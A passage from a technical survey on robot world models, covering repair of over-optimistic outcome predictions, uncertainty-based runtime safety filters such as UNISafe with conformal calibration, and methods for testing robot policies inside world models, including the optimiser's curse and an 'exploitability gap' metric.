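The model's discounting of success probably explains much of this. With γ = 0.99, the target value is just below 0.5 for a success 69 steps away and 0.13 for one 200 steps away. In a long task, even a perfect model would give many successful actions a value below the threshold. This explains the false alarms but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

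The same problem can affect any method that makes a model more pessimistic. A uniform penalty of 0.5 would reduce optimism to zero, but it would also raise false alarms to 100% and wouldn't improve the ranking. MOPO's lower bound would hold even for a model that gave every policy the lowest possible value. Developers need a test that includes both successful and failing actions, with verified outcomes, to find out whether a penalty falls mainly on the failing ones.

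### Altered demonstrations or ordinary failures

Developers could also record their own policy's failures. To compare the two sources, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times on Goal and got 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with equal numbers for each task. Both models also received the same 580 survivors and the same amount of training. The table gives the results on the 484 test failures and their successful counterparts.

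| Failures added | Optimism (%) | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 79.3 | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Policy's own failures | 66.9 | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Altered demonstrations | 46.9 | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures lowered the model's predicted values for actions in general, whereas training on altered demonstrations mainly lowered the values of failing actions. One likely reason is that the policy's failures have no closely matching successes. For 69 of the 140 failures, there was also a successful attempt from the same starting position, but the actions differed from the first step, which makes it hard for the model to learn which difference mattered.

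However, the test favours altered demonstrations, because its failures come from the same six kinds of alteration. A test on new failures by the policy might give a different result. Xu and colleagues don't conclude that ordinary failures are ineffective in general.

Altering demonstrations also produces failures faster than running a good policy. The 8,000 attempts produced one failure in every 34, while the altered demonstrations produced about one in every three or four replays. PlayWorld gets its failures from unsupervised play, which is less controlled but doesn't require anyone to choose the kinds of failure in advance.

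*DreamTrue* (2026) also trains its world model further on altered actions. Zhao and colleagues varied the position, angle and timing of grasps to produce about 62,000 simulated trajectories. Five existing world models predicted object movement little better than a frozen first frame. The best had an error 10.4% lower, and two did worse than the frozen frame. Training one of the five on the new data, with extra objectives for contact regions and surface motion, reduced by 43.3% its error in predicting how the outcomes of two actions differ.

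### Repair on a real arm

On a Franka arm, Xu and colleagues repaired Ctrl-World, a video world model, for a task in which the arm picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. This model outputs no value, so they compared the features of its predicted image *ẑ* with recorded images of the failed and the successful outcome:

*s* = distance(*ẑ*, failure) − distance(*ẑ*, success).

If *s* is positive for a failing action, the prediction is closer to success and counts as optimistic.

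CureWM reports two evaluations, each with 15 failing sequences paired with the successful originals. In the first, a control model trained only on successful demonstrations predicted success for all 15 failures, while the repaired model did so for 6. In the second, the counts were 12 and 4, for totals of 27 and 10 out of 30. Predictions for the successful actions barely changed in the first evaluation, so the repaired model had not simply become more likely to predict failure for any action.

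The repaired model was trained on 145 recordings and the control on 31, so some of the difference could come from the amount and variety of data. But the control's optimism stayed at 15 of 15 after the 24 survivors were added to its data, which suggests that the failures caused most of the difference.

Three outside raters also watched generated videos from the first evaluation without knowing the real outcomes. By majority vote, they judged that 8 of 15 videos of failing actions showed a success before the repair and none did afterwards. The distance measure had counted 13 and 6, so it exaggerates optimism, but both methods found a large improvement. (The raters compared the repaired model with the model it started from, and not with the control.)

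The real-arm trials also showed why the outcomes need checking. In the demonstrations recorded for the second evaluation, tilting the wrist at full severity caused no failures in ten trials, although MiraBench treats this alteration as certain to cause failure.

The repair was quite specific to its setting. On the new demonstrations, predictions from three of the four models were at first too inaccurate to evaluate, and all four needed further training on successful examples. Repairing the model for the cup task did not help when the robot had to pick up a cube, but repairing it with cube data did.

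### Why the robot did not improve

Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the robot succeeded in 98.7% of attempts with the released model, 96.8% with the control and 96.6% with CureWM. The control's success rate fell almost as much as CureWM's, so the small drop probably comes from the additional fine-tuning, not the altered demonstrations. There was also little room for improvement. When Cosmos Policy acts without planning, it doesn't use its predicted values to choose actions, so making those values more accurate doesn't directly help.

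On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the repair could make the robot less successful. One version, trained on altered grasps for 5,000 steps, had the largest value gap of all the RoboCasa versions, but its success at opening drawers fell from 28 to 17 of 30 attempts, and at closing double doors from 30 to 23. In Cosmos Policy, the same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions, so training on a failed sequence also teaches it to imitate the actions that failed. Training without this imitation brought success back to 30 for the doors but only to 20 for the drawers, and it shrank the value gap by more than half.

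The altered grasps also included no drawers or doors. A version that added both detected failures better than the released model, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.63, but it succeeded less often, in 25 and 26 of 30 attempts.

Developers can avoid this damage by using two copies of the network, as the Cosmos Policy team did for planning. The original copy proposes actions, and the fine-tuned one only predicts their outcomes. Developers may also be able to train a single network on failures without making its actions worse. *FACT* (2026) describes a world action model that learns to predict the consequences of failed attempts, and reports that task performance improves with more failure data.

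Accurately predicting a failure doesn't help if the robot doesn't use the prediction. *GreenWAM* (2026) examined 20 randomly chosen failures of a world action model in familiar scenes. In 19 of them, the model correctly predicted the outcome, such as the gripper never releasing a block, but the robot carried out the action anyway. In scenes with random changes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene, so better prediction could help more there.

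### The missing test with a planner

A robot benefits from a repaired model only if it uses the model's predictions to choose between actions. Xu and colleagues tried this on RoboCasa by using the model to select the best of several proposed actions, and found no statistically clear improvement in success. They did not test a planner that searches through many action sequences, or train a policy inside the repaired model.

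Such a test would be much harder to pass than the existing ones. The 484 failures on Goal come from a fixed list of alterations, whereas a planner looks for failing actions that the model still scores highly. If each failing candidate independently has a 30% chance of scoring above 0.5, the repair reduces the risk of a false success from 80% to 30% when there is one failing candidate. With ten, the chance that at least one scores above 0.5 is still 97%. The successful candidates may score higher still, but CEM samples thousands of candidates, so it has many chances to find a failing one that outscores them.

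A direct test would be to run CEM in a repaired model and execute the plan after every iteration, as Tian and colleagues did on Wall. The failures from that search could then be added to the altered demonstrations as training data, much as in Agrawal and colleagues' online world modelling.

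## Runtime filters that keep a robot out of unpredictable states

Developers who can't fully trust a world model can add a runtime filter, which checks each action that a policy or planner proposes while the robot works. The filter allows the action if it seems safe, and otherwise substitutes another action or stops the robot. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a filter called UNISafe in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. It treats unpredictable states themselves as failures. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and with UNISafe the tower fell four times.

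### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more recordings would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as the way a dropped tomato bounces, and more data would not remove it. A filter that reacts to both will interrupt the robot in situations that are familiar but noisy.

UNISafe uses a latent world model and a separate ensemble of five small networks. Each network takes the current features and the action and predicts a mean and a spread for the next features. The spread represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks represents epistemic uncertainty. UNISafe isolates the epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the average entropy (a measure of spread) of the five individual predictions from the entropy of the five combined.

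For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance *d* apart, this works out as

*u* = −ln[(1 + e^(−*d*²/4σ²)) / 2].

Suppose the networks predict a block's position and their means differ by 2 cm. If each has a σ of 0.5 cm, *u* is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69. If each has a σ of 4 cm, *u* is only 0.03, because both networks predict similarly high uncertainty about the position.

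The ensemble scores the action together with the state it starts from. Scoring only the predicted state would miss many hallucinations. For example, when a simulated car drives into an obstacle that is missing from the training data, the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, a state that looks ordinary. In a test with that car, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter based on how common the predicted state was. Novelty scores failed on planners' adversarial plans for a similar reason.

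### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

The developers set the threshold above which *u* counts as too high by applying conformal prediction to recordings they kept out of training. Seo and colleagues first give each recorded trajectory a single score, the value of *u* that only a fixed share of its steps, such as 10%, may exceed. If a ten-step trajectory has one spike of 0.90 and a next-highest value of 0.21, its score is 0.21.

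Suppose nine calibration trajectories have the scores 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.40, and the developers accept a 20% chance of a false alarm. With *N* trajectories and an accepted chance α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(*N* + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here that is the eighth score, 0.26. The score of a tenth trajectory from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth of the original nine.

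For the Jenga robot, the team used 30 trajectories and set both shares to 10%, which makes the threshold the 28th-lowest score. On average over possible calibration sets, at least 90% of new trajectories like those in the data should then have at least 90% of their steps below the threshold. With only 30 trajectories, there is about a 4% chance that the true share of trajectories meeting this condition is below 80%.

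The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar behaviour. It doesn't establish what share of unfamiliar actions the filter will catch, or whether the model's predictions are right when *u* is low. Seo and colleagues also state that it doesn't cover the robot's overall safety, which depends on other learned parts.

### Finding the actions that leave a way out

Stopping at the threshold can be too late, because a tower may already be tipping. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. It starts from a safety margin that is negative in a failure state. UNISafe's margin is

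*m*(*z*, *u*) = min{ℓ(*z*), κ(*c* − *u*)},

where *z* stands for the model's features, ℓ is a classifier trained on labelled failures, *c* is the conformal threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if *u* exceeds the threshold. The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible:

*V*(now) = min{*m*(now), max *V*(next)},

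with the maximum taken over all actions.

For example, suppose a robot has pulled a block halfway out of the tower, and the margin is 0.6. Pulling further would leave the tower standing but lead to a state with a value of −0.2, while pushing the block back would lead to one with a value of 0.4. The current value is 0.4, so the robot can still avoid failure, but only by pushing the block back.

Seo and colleagues use reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn these values and a fallback policy that maximises them. When the task policy proposes an action, UNISafe predicts the next state and allows the action if the state's value is above a small positive limit. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. If *u* is above the threshold for the fallback action too, the robot halts and waits for a person.

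Counting uncertain transitions as failures is also meant to stop the fallback policy from exploiting the model's errors.

### Jenga on a real arm

The hardware tests used a Franka arm with two cameras. The world model was trained on 720 trajectories, of which 480 succeeded, 90 failed and 150 involved no contact with the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the 50 replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty term, even though the team had given LatentSafe a stricter limit. UNISafe overrode about 19% of the actions and LatentSafe 8%.

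Every replayed sequence had originally ended in failure, so this test can't show how often UNISafe interrupts a run that would have succeeded. The team measured that in a simulated task where an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives percentages of 1,000 attempts, except in the last column, which gives the share of actions the filter overrode.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
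|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| LatentSafe | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Disagreement of means only | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |

The third filter doesn't use the spread each network predicts, so it can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe but left over a quarter of attempts unfinished. How often UNISafe leaves attempts unfinished depends on the policy it filters. With a policy trained by imitation, it lowered failures from 44% to 15% but raised unfinished attempts from 4% to 28%.

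A filter can also help a policy that was trained with an uncertainty penalty. One such policy failed in 63% of attempts at the same task. With UNISafe added, it failed in 26% and left 33% unfinished. The world model and ensemble together take less than a tenth of a second per step on a desktop computer, and the ensemble needs 2 to 4 GB of graphics memory.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

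UNISafe depends on the networks disagreeing where the model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested this on four simulated bodies, with the type of latent model that UNISafe uses. They started 50-step imagined rollouts from unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts had drifted back to familiar features that no longer matched what the body would do. The model also systematically overestimated rewards.

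Disagreement still worked over a single step, the horizon UNISafe uses to check a proposed action. But UNISafe learns its values and fallback policy from imagined rollouts of up to 30 steps, where the drift could hide errors.

An ensemble also can't detect a change in the world that its inputs don't reveal. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle while using UNISafe.

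Their own filter measures the error directly. At each step, it compares the features predicted a moment earlier with those computed from the new camera image. It then sets a radius around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value within that radius. The radius is a quantile of past errors, and the share of errors *a*ₜ that may exceed it changes after every step:

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + 0.05 (0.2 − missₜ),

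where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers *a*ₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and any other step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. With these settings, the average miss rate over *T* steps is within 17/*T* of 20%, whatever the data look like. That is 17 percentage points after 100 steps, or about seven seconds on their robot, and 1.7 points after 1,000. In practice they also cap the radius, which weakens the guarantee.

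Cao and Bansal tested their filter and three others in 480 runs on a Franka arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed both failed and successful attempts. All four filters prevented many failures under ordinary conditions. When the camera images reached the model ten steps late, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best of the others. Their filter took 40 milliseconds per step and UNISafe took 17, so both fit within the 67 milliseconds between the robot's actions.

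In a simulated task with deliberately mismatched timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but the robot often stalled because the ensemble kept flagging states as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more attempts unfinished under these conditions, and it detects an error only after the robot has acted. Its warning therefore comes too late if the first bad prediction is about the gripper releasing a part.

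### Confidence for each part of a generated video

These filters reduce uncertainty to one number per step. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, which shows where in the picture a video world model is likely to be wrong. A small network uses the video model's internal features to estimate, for every channel of every small patch of the compressed video, the probability that the generated value is within a chosen distance of the true one. C3 then converts these probabilities into a heat map over the image.

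One version trains this network with the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the patch was accurate and 0 if not. The average score is lowest when *q* equals the true probability. If 70% of similar patches are accurate, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.30.

To measure calibration, the team grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its patches that were accurate. On 83 held-out trajectories from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, the average gap was 7.3 percentage points and the largest was 17.4.

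The out-of-distribution test used 50 trajectories recorded on a WidowX arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. A model trained on Bridge, another public dataset, had an average gap of 10.0 points and a largest gap of 17.1. It therefore stayed fairly well calibrated in these scenes, although the theory guarantees calibration only for data like the training data.

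C3 can be well calibrated and still fail to pick out the errors. If 90% of all patches are accurate, a confidence of 0.9 for every patch is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding a hallucinated carrot. The correlation between confidence and error was weak, between −0.13 and −0.37 on Bridge and −0.15 on DROID, where −1 would be perfect. The researchers also chose the unfamiliar scenes themselves, and no planner searched for actions to which C3 wrongly gives high confidence.

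*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) presents S-QUBED, which gives one score for a whole text prompt and doesn't score individual regions. A language model writes ten more specific versions of the prompt, and the video model generates ten videos for each. Differences between the ten versions measure aleatoric uncertainty, here the vagueness of the prompt, while differences between videos of the same version measure epistemic uncertainty.

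The team tested calibration by checking whether prompts with higher uncertainty produced videos less similar in content to the real ones. The relationship was statistically significant at the 99% level on one dataset but only at 89.9% on the other. Neither test involved robots or deliberately unfamiliar scenes. The method is far too slow for a runtime filter because it must generate 100 videos for each prompt.

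### Calibrated on ordinary actions, used on a planner's

A conformal guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means they come from the same source. A planner breaks this assumption by selecting unusual actions. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) notes more generally that when the way of choosing actions changes, calibration concerns a different distribution of errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) relies on exchangeability for two thresholds, one for the size of the model's error and one for unfamiliar states.

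The objection means that UNISafe's limit on false alarms may not hold, so the robot may stop more often than intended. A wrong plan with a low *u* is more dangerous, and the guarantee never covered that case.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) provide the most direct test in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner steers a simulated ball through a maze containing a block that appears only in the camera image. A filter checks each action and brakes if it predicts a collision. They calibrated the filter on random actions to accept at most 2% of hazardous ones on average, then used it with CEM. They compared filters that read features from the world model itself, from a world model also trained on safety labels, and from a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

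| | No filter | World model | World model with labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random actions* | | | | |
| Hazards accepted | – | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Block hazards accepted | – | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Safe actions refused | – | 30.2 | 31.8 | 16.1 |
| *With the planner* | | | | |
| Goals reached | 72 | 39 | 32 | 72 |
| Stopped short of the goal | 0 | 61 | 68 | 22 |
| Hit a wall | 37 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
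| Hit the block | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

(In the planner runs, the separate encoder used another classifier, which refused 19.4% of safe actions.)

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the filter that used the world model's features accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. Those features had lost the block's position, although it was visible in the images. If a planner mostly ran into blocks, this filter would therefore miss hazards at several times the intended rate, even if the planner proposed nothing new.

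In the actual planner runs, collisions fell sharply with every filter, probably in part because CEM searched for a way to the goal without using the filter's score. If developers added the score to the search, CEM could exploit it too, since a filter with a 2% miss rate would accept six of 300 hazardous candidates on average.

Stricter calibration also stops the robot more often. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the accepted share of hazards to 0.2%, the filter rejected 28% of safe actions with the separate encoder and 67% with the world model's features.

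Researchers have proposed several replies to the objection. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates its error bounds on expert rollouts, arguing that these rollouts resemble what the planner encounters. This resemblance is least likely when a plan exploits the model. The models were also trained on the same rollouts, and a model's errors tend to be smaller on its training data than on new data.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* discusses weighting each calibration case by how much more often it occurs under the new way of choosing actions. If a kind of grasp makes up 1% of the calibration data and 20% of the planner's proposals, each example of it counts 20 times. Weighting can't help with actions that are missing from the calibration data. Cao and Bansal's running adjustment doesn't need the assumption for its average miss rate, but their cap on the radius makes the assumption necessary again.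 They acknowledge that the filter itself can violate the assumption, since its recovery actions may not appear in the calibration data.

The most direct fix would be to recalibrate the filter on the planner's own proposals, which Mootz and colleagues leave to future work. Calibrating for a 2% miss rate requires at least 49 hazardous proposals with known outcomes. With only 49, the threshold would be the lowest risk score among them, so the filter would refuse many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues used 598 hazards, which are easy to collect in a simulator, but a real arm would have to risk a collision for each one. The new threshold would also change which actions the robot executes, and so the situations in which the planner makes its next proposals.

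## Testing a policy in a world model before it reaches the robot

Runtime filters act while the robot is moving, but developers can also test policies in a world model beforehand and put only the promising ones on the robot. In several studies since 2025, ranking policies by their success rates in the world model gave roughly the same order as ranking them by real performance, although the predicted rates were often too high or too low. Testing this way saves robot time and allows tests that would endanger people or equipment on a real robot. But nearly all of the evidence comes from policies that had not been optimised against the world model used to test them.

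### Picking a winner is already optimisation

Keeping the version with the highest imagined score invites the optimiser's curse, even if the team trained no policy in the model.

Suppose a team has 20 versions of a policy, whose real success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of five points. The world model's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent error, also with a standard deviation of five points. If the team selects the version with the highest prediction, its predicted success rate will average 73.2% and its real one 66.6%. This is still better than picking a version at random, which would succeed 60% of the time, but half of the selected version's predicted lead over the average is error. With 200 versions, the selected version's predicted rate rises to 79.4% and its real rate to 69.7%, so the overstatement grows from 6.6 to 9.7 points.

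More imagined rollouts wouldn't remove this bias, but new trials of the winner on the real robot would give an estimate without it.

The correlation between predicted and real success rates in this example is 0.71. Under these assumptions, the real share of the winner's lead is the square of the correlation, so it is 50% at 0.71 and 81% at 0.9. A high correlation therefore limits how much the lead is overstated, but only for policies whose prediction errors resemble those of the policies already tested. A version trained inside the same model might learn a grasp that works only there, giving it a predicted success rate of 90% and a real rate of 45%. It would almost certainly win, and the correlation measured on the other 20 versions would not reveal the error.

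### Comparisons with real robots

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind VLA policy for a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 to predict four camera views from the commanded positions of the arms. They compared success rates in the model and on the real robot for 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. Each imagined episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

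The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any policy the model ranks in the wrong order with it, then averages these differences over all policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore adds little to the MMRV. For example, if three policies really succeed 70%, 64% and 30% of the time and the model swaps the first two, the violations are 0.06, 0.06 and 0, and the MMRV is 0.04.

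The study also tested unfamiliar scenes. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and the team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and a new object most. Across the four kinds of change, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, though with so few points a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Comparing five policies on new objects was harder because all of them did badly.

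Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, compared three public policies, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, on a single arm with tasks such as folding a towel and closing a laptop. Real and imagined rollouts started from the same images, and people again judged the results. The model was good at predicting whether a policy would follow its instruction, such as by reaching for the right object. But it underestimated how often the policy then completed the task, partly because real policies often try again after a failed grasp and the model sometimes failed to reproduce this. It was also imprecise about collisions and sliding objects. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so getting their order right would be weak evidence on its own.

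Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found errors in the other direction: on three of four tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the model than in reality. They trained four types of policy on real data and tested both finished and partly trained versions. Each ran from 20 starting arrangements per task, in the model and on the robot. The correlation between model and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the four tasks, in line with PlayWorld's 0.88.

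Including partly trained versions makes a high correlation easier to reach because it widens the range of scores. It is much easier to tell a policy that has barely learned the task from a finished one than to choose between two good ones, especially with only 20 trials of each. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude only that a policy that does substantially better in the model is likely to do better on the robot.

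Their model generates 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, so a 200-step episode takes about 13 seconds and a thousand episodes take less than four hours. To train it, the team recorded about 600 episodes of play per task, which took one person around six hours.

Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *WorldGym*, use a vision-language model instead of people to judge the imagined episodes. Under the protocol in *World-Gymnast* (2026), a policy acts for up to 40 steps, and the majority of five judgements decides whether it succeeded. The part of WorldGym based on the Bridge dataset has 17 tasks with ten starting images each, and takes the real success rates from published trials. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on these tasks in five world models, with three rollouts per starting image, or 1,530 rollouts per world model. The paper measures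 agreement with the real success rates across the 17 tasks for each policy, and across all 51 policy-task pairs.

Correlations of this kind can be high even if the model ranks the policies wrongly. Suppose that on the real robot, policy A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 30% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80% and 20% of the time. A world model that swaps the two policies' results ranks them wrongly on both tasks. Yet the correlation between its four predictions and the real success rates is 0.95, because the model correctly predicts that both policies do much worse on the hard task. To choose a policy, a team needs to compare policies on the same task.

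None of these results would let a team treat a policy's imagined success rate as its real one. The Veo model and Ctrl-World predicted rates that were too low, and the Interactive World Simulator mostly predicted rates that were too high. A constant offset wouldn't affect the choice between policies, but it would matter for deciding whether any of them is good enough to use. A model that underestimates the success of most policies can also still be exploited, because it may overestimate the success of the policy it ranks highest.

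### Looking for dangerous failures

The strongest reason to test a policy in a world model is that some safety tests would be dangerous to run with a real person. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that each had a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and ran their best policy in them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the world model touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid while scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

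A failure found this way is useful even if the model is often wrong, because a careful test with props can confirm it. A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the study gives examples of predicted failures that proved real but not how often the model misses dangerous behaviour. The model also hallucinates. In one episode, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

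Ordinary sampling can miss a failure that the model can generate. A video model generates many possible futures for the same actions, and if beans spill in 5% of them, ten samples have a 60% chance of showing no spill. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers the model towards such failures instead of relying on random sampling to produce one.

With the method's fixed sampling procedure, the same starting noise and actions always give the same video. StressDream therefore searches for noise that leads to a bad outcome. A person describes the outcome in words, such as coffee beans spilling. A vision-language model watches the generated video and answers whether it happened, which gives the score

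log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no).

The program changes the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score, generates a new video, and repeats this about ten times. Computing that direction exactly would mean tracing the effect of each change back through 50 denoising steps. StressDream uses an approximation that avoids this tracing. In a test on Ctrl-World, the approximation raised the score but the exact calculation did not.

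Without a restriction, the search would exploit the video model by finding strange noise that produces a spill no matter what the robot does. StressDream therefore penalises noise that doesn't look random. One penalty is based on the length of the noise vector. For Ctrl-World, the vector contains 57,600 numbers, and a random vector of that size almost always has a length within three units of 240. Other penalties discourage regular patterns across the image and correlations between the numbers.

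StressDream was tested on a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed a fifth of the time, where the action sequences that could lead to a crash were known. It found most of them and raised few false alarms. Without the penalties, it also generated crashes that couldn't happen. Taking the worst of ten ordinary samples avoided false alarms but missed many possible crashes.

Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Ctrl-World on six robot-arm tasks and replayed the actions from 100 real failures in it. With ordinary sampling, the imagined videos reproduced 54% of the failures, and many showed a success instead. With StressDream, they reproduced 94%. StressDream's steering also depended on the scene. It produced spills from an open bag of coffee, but not from a closed bag of coffee or an open bag of sticky sweets.

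The team then used StressDream to weight training data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 40 successful demonstrations per task, and gave a tenth of the normal weight to any demonstration that StressDream could turn into a failure. The policy's real-world success rate was 71%, compared with 39% when all demonstrations counted equally. Some of the demonstrations had apparently succeeded by luck, and the policy did better when it copied them less.

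StressDream also predicted failures for some recordings of successful attempts. These predictions could be false alarms, or the movements could have been risky and happened to work. One recording of each movement isn't enough to tell which. False alarms waste time but are safer than missed failures, which could cause an accident.

But StressDream can only find failures that the world model can generate. When it steered a driving model trained without any collisions towards a crash, the model made the other car vanish instead. A world model that tends to predict success for actions that fail, like those tested in CureWM, could pass a bad policy for the same reason. The score can also rise without any meaningful change in the video, so the search can exploit the vision-language model too. The search is also slow. With the driving model, 20 steps took about 30 minutes on an H100 processor, so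 100 test situations would take about two days.

### Realistic video and reliable judges

Realistic video may not be enough to make a world model suitable for testing a policy. Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WFM-Eval* that realism scores such as FVD miss errors that matter to a robot, like objects that appear from nowhere or vanish. They counted these errors in videos from five generators, which received an image and an instruction instead of robot actions.

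The rankings depended heavily on the robot. NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict2 hallucinated least on recordings of a humanoid and most on recordings of a two-armed kitchen robot, while HunyuanVideo 1.5 rose from third place to first. On the humanoid recordings, the newer Predict2.5 placed objects more steadily than Predict2 but hallucinated more of them. Policies built on Predict2 also did better on LIBERO, with 95.5% success compared with 86.7% for those built on Predict2.5. This comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't establish that fewer hallucinated objects lead to better policies.

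*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two other benchmarks, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, whose results are direct evidence that realism and usefulness can diverge. In WorldArena, world models ranked differently on how their video looked than on how well they served tasks such as planning and policy evaluation. In RoboWM-Bench, video quality poorly predicted whether a robot could carry out the generated behaviour. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied what makes a world model reliable for evaluating policies, using seven world models, eight tasks and more than 324,000 rollouts. It points to the choice of metric, the training data, how the model receives actions and its memory of earlier frames.

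Automated judges add errors of their own. In WFM-Eval, the best vision-language model agreed with people about task completion on 74.4% of clips. Some judges reported success too often and others reported failure too often, and combining them didn't solve the problem. Taking the majority of five answers from one model, as WorldGym does, reduces random variation but not consistent bias. The 2026 rerun of WorldGym used Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o, and newer judges may well be better.

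### Measuring exploitation itself

Agreement on a fixed set of policies can't show what happens once something optimises against the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Yu and colleagues propose to measure this directly. Let *A* be the policy that results from optimising in the model, and *B* the policy that the team started with. As before, *J* is the real value and *Ĵ* the value in the model. They define

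policy lift = *J*(*A*) − *J*(*B*)

exploitability gap = *Ĵ*(*A*) − *J*(*A*).

Lift measures whether optimisation improved the policy, and the gap measures how much the world model overestimates the optimised policy's performance. Both can be calculated from the Doom experiment described at the start. The table uses random play as the starting policy.

| Temperature | Exploitability gap | Policy lift |
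|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,893 | −17 |
| 0.50 | 1,864 | −14 |
| 1.00 | 277 | 658 |
| 1.15 | −174 | 882 |
| 1.30 | −21 | 543 |

The two settings with a huge gap produced no improvement. But the setting with the gap closest to zero didn't produce the largest improvement, so a developer needs to know both the gap and the improvement.

The gap also reflects both exploitation and the model's ordinary bias. If a model underrates most policies by 15 points, a gap of zero for the optimised policy means the model overrates it by 15 points relative to the others. Developers should therefore compare the optimised policy's gap with the gaps for policies not optimised in the model.

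Yu and colleagues surveyed roughly forty studies of world models for decision-making. About a dozen reported whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. Their count relies on the metrics they recorded for each study, so they may have missed results in appendices. Some newer work comes close to reporting the gap. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trains policies by reinforcement learning inside each world model and then scores them in the original simulator, which measures lift. *World-Gymnast* evaluates its trained policies both in WorldGym and on real arms, as measuring the gap requires.

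Optimising against a model doesn't always produce a large gap. The Ctrl-World team generated 400 imagined attempts per task at following unfamiliar instructions, had people pick out 25 to 50 successes, and trained π0.5 on those. The policy's success rate on the real robot rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. The optimisation was mild, with one round of selection by human judges, and it relied on what the model predicted best, namely which object the robot would go for. The team doesn't expect the model to be accurate enough to improve the finer movements in tasks the policy already knows.

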